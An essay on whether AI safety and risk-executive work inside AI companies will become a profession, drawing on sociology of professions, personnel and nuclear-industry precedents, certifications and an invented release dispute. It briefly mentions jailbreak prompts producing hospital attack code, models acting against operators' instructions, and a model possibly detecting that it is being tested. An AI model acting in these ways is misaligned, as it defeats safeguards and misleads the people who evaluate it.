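# AI safety as a profession inside companies, and the authority of AI risk executives

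## What AI risk roles are, and what makes an occupation a profession

An AI risk executive is a senior employee whose main duty is to judge and limit the risks of a company's AI systems. Titles include head of safety, head of preparedness, responsible scaling officer and chief responsible AI officer. These posts draw the most attention at the frontier AI companies, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each new model requires a deployment decision, which is whether to release it to customers or use it widely inside the company. Before that decision, staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against its operators' instructions. Most of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses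 severe risks and decides whether to proceed.

Will this work become a profession, meaning an occupation whose members largely control who may do the work and what counts as doing it well? And could the executives who lead it stop or change a release that their company wants?

An occupation can have a great deal of standing without much power, although doctors and judges have both. In *Theory and the Professions*, the sociologist Eliot Freidson (1989) took an example from a study of the Chicago bar by John Heinz and Edward Laumann. Lawyers in large firms that served corporations had more prestige than neighborhood lawyers who served individuals and small businesses, but less power over their clients. Someone can also have power without professional standing. The founders of a company could write into its bylaws that no model goes out without the consent of one engineer they trust. That engineer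 would hold a veto without any credential, association or code of conduct, and the founders could take it away by rewriting the bylaws.

### The posts that exist

OpenAI's safety posts change so often that a list of them goes out of date within months. Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems in 2024. His work covered tests for dangerous capabilities and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. He left in July 2026 and Saachi Jain took over as interim head, according to *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), an article on the technology news site TNW. Dylan Scandinaro was OpenAI's head of preparedness, and his team assessed catastrophic risks. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded that team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry,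 and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the individual subjects, or that Scandinaro has moved to a narrower job on AI self-improvement.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a part in release decisions and is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a framework for catastrophic risks that Anthropic describes as voluntary. The role depends on a document that the employer can amend, and Anthropic amends it often, with three new versions taking effect between late April and early July 2026.

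Chief responsible AI officers usually have a broader brief, dealing with fairness, privacy and transparency as much as catastrophic risk, and with many products instead of one flagship model. Microsoft gave the title to Natasha Crampton, whose office writes the company's internal rules for building and using AI.

Governments have created a related post, the chief AI officer. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-24-10, that gave the larger federal agencies 60 days to appoint one. A successor memorandum in April 2025 kept the position, whose legal duties are discussed later. *The New Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Role*, by the research firm Forrester, highlights the 2024 memorandum's requirement that the officer hold senior executive service rank or its equivalent. The same office set no such requirement when it told agencies to appoint chief data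 officers in 2019, and Forrester thought that job varied from agency to agency as a result. The chief AI officer's duties were to strengthen governance, advance the use of AI and manage its risks. Forrester saw no conflict among these duties and likened the post to that of a chief risk officer who treats risk management as a way to move faster.

*The Urgent Need for a Chief Artificial Intelligence Risk Officer (CAIRO)* (2025), by the attorney and consultant Charles Cresson Wood, attributes the whole problem to a conflict of interest. Wood argues that in many companies the chief AI officer both promotes AI and manages its risks, and that when one person must choose between the two, that person tends to choose profit. He compares this with the old rule for company checks, which has one person make out the check, another review it and a third sign it. He proposes a separate chief AI risk officer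 who reports to a different superior, preferably the chief legal officer or the chief risk officer. This officer would consider risks beyond single systems, such as the effect on an industry when all its firms rely on one model with a hidden flaw. The officer would also make contingency plans for AI systems that act without authorization, arrange special insurance and educate the board. The paper appeared in the journal of the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), and ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors and security specialists, published a shorter version.

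The argument for dividing the duties is plausible, but the evidence offered for it is thin. Wood suggested that combining them helps explain why so many AI projects fail. The failure rate is about 85% in the ISACA version and 30 to 50% in the ISSA version, and neither figure separates companies that combine the duties from companies that divide them. The officer Wood proposed would ask hard questions, raise neglected risks, propose policies and oversee projects to reduce risk, but would not have the power to stop a release.

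Wood pointed to the precedent of information security, for which companies had already learned that they needed a separate officer. That title and the title of chief risk officer date from the 1990s. A chief risk officer (CRO) oversees a company's risk-taking as a whole. James Lam, who took the title at the finance company GE Capital in 1993, usually gets credit as the first. Until then most financial firms had left credit risk, market risk and operational failures to separate departments. A chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for protecting a company's computer systems and data. The first was Steve Katz, whom Citicorp hired in 1995 after a group working from Russia had broken into its cash-management system and moved about $10 million out of customers' accounts. In both cases an employer created the title to address its own concern. No law required the post and no professional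 body controlled who could fill it, and roughly the same is true of AI risk executives today.

### Four grades of authority

Job titles reveal little about how much power AI risk executives have. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, plans to release a model on March 1. The risk executive's team finds that in 4 of 200 attempts, a tester's prompts get past the model's safeguards and produce working code for attacking a hospital's network. She wants six weeks to fix this. The chief executive thinks 4 in 200 is tolerable and wants to launch before a competitor does.

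If she has only a recommendation power, she can advise for or against the release, but someone else decides. She writes a memo objecting to the release, the chief executive reads it, and the company releases the model on March 1 anyway. This is an override, a superior's decision to go ahead against an officer's objection. It has few immediate consequences for the chief executive, but the memo may matter later if a hospital is attacked and a court or regulator asks who knew what.

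Now suppose Larkfield requires joint approval, so that the launch needs both her signature and the head of product's. If she withholds hers, the launch stops until the head of product either persuades her or gets the chief executive to overrule her. If she could only make a recommendation, the launch would go ahead unless the chief executive acted on her advice.

A right to escalate lets her take the dispute past the chief executive to the board of directors, whose members, at least on paper, do not owe their jobs to the chief executive. Some boards have a committee for this purpose. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026) described OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as having a role in overseeing the company's risk management. However, directors meet rarely and learn most of what they know from management. Much also depends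 on whether the release waits while the board considers the dispute. If Larkfield may launch on March 1 and the board meets on March 20, she can only complain to the board after the launch.

An AI risk executive with a veto can stop a release, and no other executive, including the chief executive, can override her. The chief executive can fix the model, persuade her to approve the release, or ask the board to change the rule or remove her. The possibility of removal weakens any veto that rests on a company's own rules, because an officer who is easy to dismiss can probably use her veto only once.

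A risk executive's formal grade of authority can also differ from their real influence. A recommendation to a chief executive who has never released a model against advice carries more force than a veto that its holder dares not use. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization keeps a formal structure for show while the real work goes on as before. Larkfield would be a fair example if it had a strong veto on paper but habitually settled every launch date before the risk team had seen the model.

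### Whom the officer answers to

An AI risk officer's freedom to use these powers depends partly on her reporting line, meaning the person or body that she answers to and that sets her pay and can dismiss her. If she reports to a head of research whose bonus depends on launching a model in March, she risks her pay and job by objecting. If she reports to a committee of the board, she has more protection but may hear about the model later than the researchers do. In some companies, the chief executive supervises the officer's daily work, but the board must approve her dismissal.

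OpenAI changed a reporting line of this kind in July 2026. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. According to TNW, Chen's reason was that safety work should enter earlier and more directly into decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Both points can be true, since a team that works alongside researchers may well prevent more problems day to day and still be in a worse position on the rare occasion when it has to oppose a launch.

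Banks and other large companies often divide such duties using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors has done most to promote. It separates the people who take risks from those who oversee them, and both from the internal auditors who check their work. At Larkfield, the engineers and product managers take the risks and are responsible for managing them day to day. The risk executive and her staff set limits, test the engineers' claims and challenge their decisions. Internal audit checks whether the tests took place, whether the risk staff saw the results in time and whether anyone ignored the rules, and it reports to the board. It does not judge the AI model itself. Wood insisted that the chief AI risk officer "is not an audit role", which puts the post among the overseers.

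The model fits an AI company less neatly than it fits a bank. Testing whether a new system can carry out a cyberattack takes much the same skill as building it, so the overseers tend to come from among the builders and may need the builders' help and computers. When a company moves risk specialists into its product and research teams, taking a risk and overseeing it become even harder to separate. But TNW, discussing OpenAI, wrote that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and many security departments have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for that reason. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks.

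### What makes an occupation a profession

Sociologists use "profession" more narrowly than everyday English, where it is often just a polite word for a job. *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, by Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, defines an occupation as a community of people with similar skills who do common and fairly lasting tasks. A profession is an occupation that has convinced others, especially the state and the public, to grant it a special status. Professionalization is the process by which an occupation gains control over its work. Sociologists have disagreed about how this happens, and three of their accounts are relevant to AI risk work.

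The oldest account, in the sociologist Harold Wilensky's *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), describes a typical sequence of steps, based on the histories of eighteen occupations. First, people begin to do the work full time. Then a training school opens, and later a university course. Practitioners form a local association and then a national one, the state begins to license them, and the association adopts a formal code of ethics. AI risk work has taken the first step, since companies employ people to do it full time.

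Wilensky did not think that most occupations would become professions, and the article's title mocked people who thought they would. One obstacle is knowledge so general and vague that laypeople believe they already have it, or so narrow and specific that others can reduce it to a routine. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (Wilensky, 1980), Wilensky called this the article's most original theme and regretted that readers had neglected it. A strong profession rests on a mixture of book learning and judgment that people acquire only under supervision. This is relevant to AI safety, where asking whether a risk is acceptable looks like something any sensible manager could do, and running a standard set of tests looks like something a computer could do.

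The 1964 article also drew on data from 490 professors, lawyers and engineers. Wilensky concluded that bureaucracy may weaken the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy. The service ideal is the commitment to put the good of those served before one's own gain. If Wilensky's conclusion holds for AI companies, a risk specialist might stay free to choose their methods but gradually come to put the launch schedule first.

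By the late 1960s many sociologists were dissatisfied with lists of traits and stages. According to Muzio and colleagues, critics objected that the lists idealized nineteenth-century law and medicine and did not explain how particular occupations had become powerful. An occupation can found an association and write a code without gaining recognition from anyone outside it.

Andrew Abbott's book *The System of Professions* (1988) centers on competition between occupations for jurisdiction, Abbott's term for an accepted claim to a kind of problem, such as doctors' claim to illness. A later review of the book, also entitled *The system of professions*, describes this as a contest over problems that can be solved. An occupation claims a problem by diagnosing it, reasoning about it and prescribing a treatment. It needs abstract knowledge to do this, because abstraction allows it to redefine old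 problems and seize new ones. The contest takes place in the law, public opinion and the workplace, and an occupation may win in one and lose in another. The contest can also end without outright victory, with one group working under another, as nurses long did under doctors, or having only a right to advise on a problem that another group controls.

In Abbott's theory, how many steps AI safety has taken toward becoming a profession matters less than which other occupations claim the same problem. Machine-learning engineers, security officers, lawyers, compliance staff and outside testers can all claim to answer whether a model is safe to release, but they frame the question differently. Engineers treat an unsafe model as a defect to fix, for example, while lawyers treat it as a liability. If AI risk specialists ended up with a right to advise while engineers kept the decision, under Abbott's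 theory that would be a settlement of the contest, and perhaps a lasting one.

Freidson began instead by asking who controls the work. Consumers can control it by choosing what to buy, and managers or the state can control it by giving orders. In a profession, the members of the occupation control the work, as well as recruitment and training. *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (Freidson, 2001) developed this into a contrast between three ideal types, the market, bureaucracy and professionalism. Skilled crafts have also controlled their own work, but a profession claims formal, theoretical knowledge that its members teach in universities. Full control also requires that members alone, or almost alone, may perform certain tasks, and that only members may supervise and evaluate that work. A hospital cannot appoint a marketing executive as its chief surgeon, but Larkfield could appoint one to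 its top risk post.

Freidson argued that an occupation has only its knowledge and skill. To win such control, it must organize and persuade those with power, above all the state, that its work is unusually valuable, that outsiders cannot judge it and that members will not abuse their monopoly. Freidson thought professions rarely live up to these claims, though their privileges have proved hard to remove. Professionals can decide how to work when their clients are many, scattered and individually weak, but clients who are few, sophisticated and powerful "will call many of the shots". The handful of companies that build frontier AI may be the clearest example of this kind of client.

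These theories were based largely on the self-employed doctor or lawyer, while an AI risk specialist is usually an employee. Muzio and colleagues distinguish organizations that professionals own or control, such as law firms, from larger organizations where they work under others' control, as in a corporation's finance department. AI risk staff work in the second kind. The more recent idea of corporate professionalization covers occupations that form in and around large employers. In *Towards corporate professionalization*, Muzio, Hodgson and colleagues found that management consultants, project managers and executive headhunters had been trying to professionalize, though scholars had generally thought them unwilling or unable to do so.

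They took a different route from doctors. Their associations admit companies as well as individuals. They certify what a person can do on the job, and they rely on employers to prefer certified people rather than on a legal monopoly. They also justify themselves more by their value to clients than by service to the public. AI risk specialists could plausibly take this route, since it needs no statute and the big employers have reasons to want a common standard for hiring. But it would give those employers a role in governing the occupation. An association that depends on AI companies for members and money might certify competence well, but it might not support a member who refused to sign off on a release at one of those companies.

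## The view that AI safety will become a profession

Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, told a Scottish technology conference in September 2026 that the AI industry must professionalize to give the public confidence that AI is safe, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*. For AI safety in particular, the case rests on how quickly the occupation has taken Wilensky's steps and on two precedents, American personnel departments and American nuclear plants, where specialists inside companies gained real influence.

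### Wilensky's steps so far

Full-time work, the first step, is growing fast. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, said that vacancies connected with AI safety had risen 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a report on a Ukrainian technology site. OpenAI was offering up to $325,000 a year for a data scientist on its safety team. But the category is loose. The Google job listed in the same report was for a strategist on child and family safety policy, which has little to do with judging whether a new model could attack a hospital's network. Far fewer people work on severe risks. Perhaps 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research, and even that estimate rests partly on staff pages and guesswork.

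AI governance is a larger occupation, whose members write and run the internal rules, records and reviews by which a company controls its use of AI. In the spring of 2024 the IAPP, an association that began with privacy officers, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) reported that 77% of their organizations were working on AI governance, and that only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional staff within a year. A 2025 survey of the IAPP's own community, reported in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025), found a median salary of $151,800 for people who worked only on AI governance, compared with $123,000 for those who worked only on privacy. The median for people in technical AI governance roles at technology companies was $221,000. In Britain, *2026 Data Privacy and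 AI Governance Salary and bonus trends* (2026), by the recruiter Barclay Simpson, puts pay at £125,000 to £150,000 for heads of AI governance and £140,000 to £250,000 for chief AI officers.

The next step in Wilensky's sequence is a training school, and AI safety has something close to one in MATS, a nonprofit fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organizations. Fellows in its winter 2027 cohort will receive $19,200 to live on and $24,000 of computing. The program has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, according to its notice *Applying to MATS*, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. It reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The mentoring is close to the supervised practice that Wilensky thought a strong profession needs, because much of what a good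 evaluator knows is hard to write down.

MATS is also very selective. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the program's admissions. The analysis also found that, across three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted which applicants got in but did not predict how mentors later rated their work. Mentors see only the people who passed the selection, which makes any such correlation harder to detect. Still, an occupation needs a way to judge competence if it is to control who enters, and AI safety seems to be at an early stage of developing one. Formal entry requirements are fairly loose for now. Most of the entry programs in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) state that applicants need neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

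Universities have started to support training in AI evaluation and governance. A graduate school in Valencia sponsored a five-month program in AI evaluation in 2026 and took 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants. Mason-Williams (2026), one of the fellows, wrote in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* that the organizers wanted to relieve a shortage of evaluators and establish evaluation as an academic discipline in its own right. Oxford will admit the first students to a one-year master's degree in law, governance and AI in 2027–28, according to *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc*, from its Department of Politics and International Relations. That degree is more for future policymakers, regulators and leaders than for people who will test models.

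People in AI governance have mostly skipped the step of founding their own associations, because older ones have expanded into the field. The IAPP has more than 160 local chapters, and ISACA has more than 195,000 members. On September 30, 2026, the IAPP published a framework that sets out who counts as an AI governance professional. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* divides the field into executive functions and a range of professional profiles, each with its own duties and skills. In Abbott's terms, this is a claim to jurisdiction by an occupation that already had jurisdiction over a neighboring field. Researchers have a newer body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, but it does not control who may work in the field.

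Both older associations sell certificates. The IAPP has offered its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional exam since April 2024. Candidates need no prior qualification and answer 100 multiple-choice questions in two hours and 45 minutes, according to *What is AIGP?* by Training Camp, a company that prepares people for the exam. ISACA opened the exam for its Advanced in AI Risk certificate on April 15, 2026. Candidates for that certificate need experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 earlier certificates, according to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*. ISACA had already introduced certificates in AI audit and AI security management.

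Licensing has not gone beyond proposals. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, argued that the state should require engineers to have a license to build commercial AI products, and that the engineers should set technical and ethical standards and police one another. Sharma reasons that engineers now act on the orders of companies that want profit, that governments lack the speed and expertise to fix this alone, and that lawsuits have mostly failed. A license would move control over design from the company to the engineer. But Sharma would license the people who build AI, which might leave separate risk specialists with less to do.

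A smaller version of this idea is already in force in health care. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHS England requires both the manufacturers of health software and the organizations that deploy it to name a Clinical Safety Officer. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and is accountable for the system's safety documentation. The officer's standing comes from medicine or nursing, though, so the requirement does not add to the standing of a new occupation.

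The last step is a formal code. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes one with eight principles for researchers who make claims about safety. Navaie argues that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, while safety research has to show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it. A high average score is weak evidence of this, because the rare failures are what matter. The code would therefore have researchers register their hypotheses in advance, publish failed results, keep a running list of what they do not know, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Reviewers would score each principle from 0 (absent) to 2 (met).

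Navaie tried out a set of related markers on ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and those were the papers on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) and robustness, where such testing is the subject. Navaie acknowledged that ten papers rated by one coder cannot establish a rate for the whole field.

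The code is one academic's proposal to journals, funders and laboratories, and it has no membership to enforce it. It covers claims in research, but not what a specialist owes the public when an employer ignores a finding. It may still be useful to a would-be profession, because knowing how to justify a claim that something will not happen is a promising candidate for the abstract knowledge a profession needs in Abbott's theory. Lay managers do not know how to do it, and nobody has reduced it to a routine.

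### How a vague duty creates specialists

Wilensky's steps describe what an aspiring profession does but not why employers would pay for it. The history of American personnel officers, which the sociologist Frank Dobbin tells in *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), gives a plausible reason.

In 1961 President Kennedy ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination, and in 1964 the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by employers generally. Neither explained in detail what a company had to do. Executives worried about lawsuits and lost contracts but did not know how to avoid them, so personnel managers offered advice. At first they recommended writing a nondiscrimination policy and recruiting more widely. In the 1970s they added job descriptions, posted vacancies, salary grades and formal performance reviews, on the theory that a supervisor who has to follow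 a written procedure has less room for prejudice. Most of these were existing personnel tools. As large employers adopted them, judges and federal agencies began to treat them as evidence of good faith, which gave other employers a reason to copy them.

The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the 1980s, which might have put the specialists out of work. Instead, they recast equal opportunity programs as diversity management and defended them as a way to get more out of a changing workforce. They also took on harassment training, complaint procedures and help for working parents. Personnel managers had been installing complaint procedures for years when the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that employers could defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care, for instance through such a procedure. In *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998),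 Dobbin and John Sutton argued that the vagueness of American law caused this growth. Clerks could have applied a precise rule, but companies needed specialists to work out what a vague one required, and those specialists kept finding more for companies to do.

AI companies now face similar duties, such as the European Union's requirement that providers of the most capable models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Some of Dobbin's sequence is already visible. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, even among organizations that did not yet use AI, 30% were working on AI governance. Privacy departments were mainly responsible for it in 22% of organizations, legal and compliance departments in another 22%, and IT departments in 17%. Sentinella and colleagues reported that where privacy staff were in charge, 67% of respondents were confident that they could comply with the EU's AI Act, a significantly higher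 share than elsewhere. But the survey, run by an association of privacy professionals, measured confidence and did not check whether the companies complied.

*An Open Letter to the New Chief AI Officer* (Petre, 2026) shows the remit widening. Petre is head of marketing at Ethisphere, an ethics and compliance firm that surveyed 134 senior compliance leaders in June 2026. Nearly 75% had a written policy on AI use, but only 28% monitored or audited how staff used the tools. Petre recommended more governance work, including an inventory of AI systems, documented risk reviews, a formal approval step for every AI product a company buys and a regular report to the board. She presented this work as a way for companies to move faster and get better results. Personnel specialists made much the same change in the 1980s, when they went from justifying their work as legal protection to justifying it as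 a business advantage. Ethisphere has an obvious interest in its advice, but personnel consultants also had an interest in theirs, and it spread anyway.

Personnel management is a limited precedent for the view that AI safety will become a profession. Personnel managers gained departments, budgets, a national association and certificates, and almost every large American employer now has a human resources office. But an employer may still put anyone it likes in charge of that office. In Freidson's terms, the occupation never won control over its own work. If AI governance follows the same path, its practitioners will probably shape procedures at most large companies without having final authority over any decision.

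### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

Personnel officers also had thousands of employers, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The American nuclear industry was small too, and is a better precedent for companies raising one another's standards. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, has called for AI labs to operate like nuclear plants.

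On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission blamed training, management and attitudes at least as much as equipment, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Joseph Rees studied INPO's first decade and a half in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

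INPO's main tool was the peer review. A team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants spent about two weeks at a plant, watching operators and maintenance crews work and comparing what they saw with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then graded the plant and gave the results to the utility's chief executive. It kept the reports from the public, which made plant staff more willing to talk. But once a year it gathered the chief executives and showed them everyone's grades by name. Executives who had ignored their own plant managers' complaints found it much harder to ignore a poor grade that their peers could see.

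This pressure did not always work on its own. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing account of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply across the industry during the 1980s, and Rees gave INPO much of the credit. The commission had also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

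INPO succeeded partly because every utility expected to suffer for the next accident, whoever caused it, which is what Rees's title refers to. A utility that defied INPO could also expect harsher attention from the regulator, which could close its plants, and the industry's mutual insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff had trained in the same navy program, so they broadly agreed on what a well-run reactor looked like. Finally, most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another.

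The AI companies meet the first of these conditions, at least in part. There are few of them, and a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all. They also have a weak version of the common culture, since many of their safety staff have come through the same few fellowships or moved from one company to another. The other conditions are missing or doubtful. No American agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The companies compete for the same customers, so a six-week delay is costly, and a frank account of how a model failed may reveal how its developers built it. They also lack agreed measures like those INPO uses to rank plants. Navaie pointed out that safety researchers have no long record of accidents from which to calculate failure rates and no settled list of the ways a model can fail.

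INPO is still encouraging for the professional view, because it shows that specialists can gain authority over powerful employers without owning the firm or holding a professional license the firm needs. They gained it collectively, through a body that could appeal to their managers' superiors. But the utilities set up that body after an accident frightened them, and they might not have done so earlier.

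### What the certificates leave out

Most of the progress along Wilensky's steps has been in AI governance, which is the main weakness in the case for this view. According to ISACA's outline of the Advanced in AI Risk exam, 42% of the exam covers running a risk program, such as choosing controls, reporting to management and planning for incidents. Another 37% covers governance, policy and legal compliance. The remaining 21% covers the life cycle of an AI system, and one of its four topics combines testing and validating a model with training it. The outline also lists 23 tasks, including judging uses of AI against the organization's appetite for risk, adding AI to existing risk registers and advising on contracts. These skills are useful to a bank or a retailer that buys its models from someone else.

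They would be of less help at Larkfield, where 4 of 200 attempts produced working attack code. Someone with every current certificate could document that result correctly, enter it in the risk register and report it to the board on time. Deciding whether 4 in 200 is dangerous takes different knowledge, because it requires judging whether the testers were as skilled as real attackers, how much the code would help a person who could not have written it, and whether the model behaved differently because it had detected the test. MATS and the program in Valencia teach skills much closer to these, but neither gives its graduates a credential that an employer must respect.

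AI safety work is currently split between two occupations, AI governance and frontier evaluation. AI governance has associations, exams and demand created by law, but its knowledge may be too close to ordinary compliance work to support an exclusive claim to the field. Frontier evaluation has difficult knowledge and plenty of applicants, but few members, few employers and no common qualification. The case that AI safety will become a profession is much stronger if the two merge, with evaluators supplying the expertise and governance associations supplying the organization. They could merge fairly quickly, since respondents to the IAPP's survey already expected skills such as red-teaming to become more necessary. But they may stay separate, because their members mostly work in different companies and disagree about what AI safety is.

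Defenders of the professional view correctly reply that other professions also began with weak credentials. When the educator Abraham Flexner surveyed the 155 medical schools of the United States and Canada in 1910, most admitted students who had never been to college. New York created the title of certified public accountant in 1896, when companies had no general duty to hire one. Demand became secure only in 1933 and 1934, when Congress required companies that sold securities to the public to have independent accountants certify their financial statements. An exam's focus on paperwork in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to what it will test in 2046.

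However, the reply draws on medicine and accounting, which people remember because they succeeded. Many other occupations acquired an association and a certificate and went no further. After publishing the 1964 article, Wilensky was "astonished" by how many leaders of professional associations read it and asked him to help them achieve professional status. He declined. He expected most new occupations to become mixtures of profession and bureaucracy, with associations that were neither trade unions nor professional bodies in the old sense. AI governance already looks rather like this. Frontier evaluation is harder to place, and much may depend on whether someone creates a demanding qualification for it and a major AI company, an insurer or a regulator then insists on hiring people who hold it.

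## The view that AI safety will remain a company function

On this view, AI safety is a job that each company defines for itself, much as it defines the job of a product manager, and can redefine at will. OpenAI did so in July 2026, when it moved its safety teams into research. A demanding qualification for people who test frontier models would need examiners who agree on its content, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will agree soon or that employers would care much if they did. Software engineering in the United States is a close precedent. It had associations, a code of ethics and eventually a national licensing exam, but the exam ended because almost nobody took it.

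### Disagreement about what the field covers

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. Many researchers say they define the field broadly, to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a study of racial bias in hiring software belongs as much as a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In practice, many of these researchers treat the field as mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others define it by its methods, as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify a system's hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk. That definition excludes philosophical work on what values an AI system should have, and most proposals for regulation.

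Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition because it lets people judge each effort on its merits. But that definition would be a poor basis for an exam, since few people could master both employment discrimination and virology. A narrower syllabus would exclude people who already consider themselves AI safety specialists. Neither side has much reason to concede, because the boundaries of a discipline affect who counts as an expert and whom policymakers consult.

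Specialists also disagree about whether testing a model can show that it is safe. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argued that it cannot. He was responding to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe considered this closer to a definition of reliability, which a single component can have. He argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, their instructions and the organization around them. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can assess a model's safety without knowing how people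 will use it.

If Dobbe is right, Larkfield's four successful attacks measure how reliable the model's safeguards are but cannot alone show whether a release would be safe. Many frontier evaluators would partly agree, since they also ask who will get the model and what attackers can already do. But they have to advise on a release before most of the model's uses exist, so they cannot wait for the kind of evidence Dobbe wants. Aircraft designers share a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie cites that figure and explains that alignment researchers cannot set a comparable one, because they lack aviation's record of failures and study systems that keep changing.

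### Other occupations that claim the work

Dobbe's objection comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organizations. Some of its advocates now claim AI safety for their own discipline. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are open about it: "This argument is about jurisdiction". (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars.)

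Kroll and colleagues argue from past disasters that tests of a model reveal little about the safety of the product and the company around it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in cold weather was dangerous, but pressure at NASA and its contractor led them to launch anyway. Kroll and colleagues also say that investigators could not trace the Chernobyl disaster to any one failed component. They want people who study these larger systems to have the authority that now goes to elite developers. They would also set aside the "existential" risks of hypothetical future AI systems, which worry many frontier evaluators most.

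The disasters do show that knowing about a danger is not enough to prevent it, but not that a specialist in accidents could do an evaluator's job. Someone who had mastered the Challenger inquiry might still be unable to tell whether Larkfield's model had written working attack code. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether their discipline's best-known method of finding hazards will work on systems that learn from examples instead of following a specification.

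Security staff and lawyers have claims too. Larkfield's security department could treat the four successful attacks as a reason for stricter account checks and closer monitoring after release. Its lawyers could insist on controlling who sees the test results, in case a hospital sues. The IAPP's survey found that companies already differ on which department leads AI governance. An employer can hire people from all of these occupations and leave the decision to a general manager, without having to decide which occupation is right.

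Kroll and colleagues describe a company function of this kind that works well, site reliability engineering. Site reliability engineers keep large internet services running. Their main tool is an error budget, an amount of failure that management agrees in advance to accept. If a service is meant to be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company holds back new features. Senior managers can often override the rule, but the engineers deliberately make this difficult and expect a review afterward. The engineers have no license or professional monopoly, but companies follow the rule because outages damage their own business. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a company has less reason to bind itself when safety conflicts with its interests, and they think the pressure must then come from outside, for instance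 from regulators.

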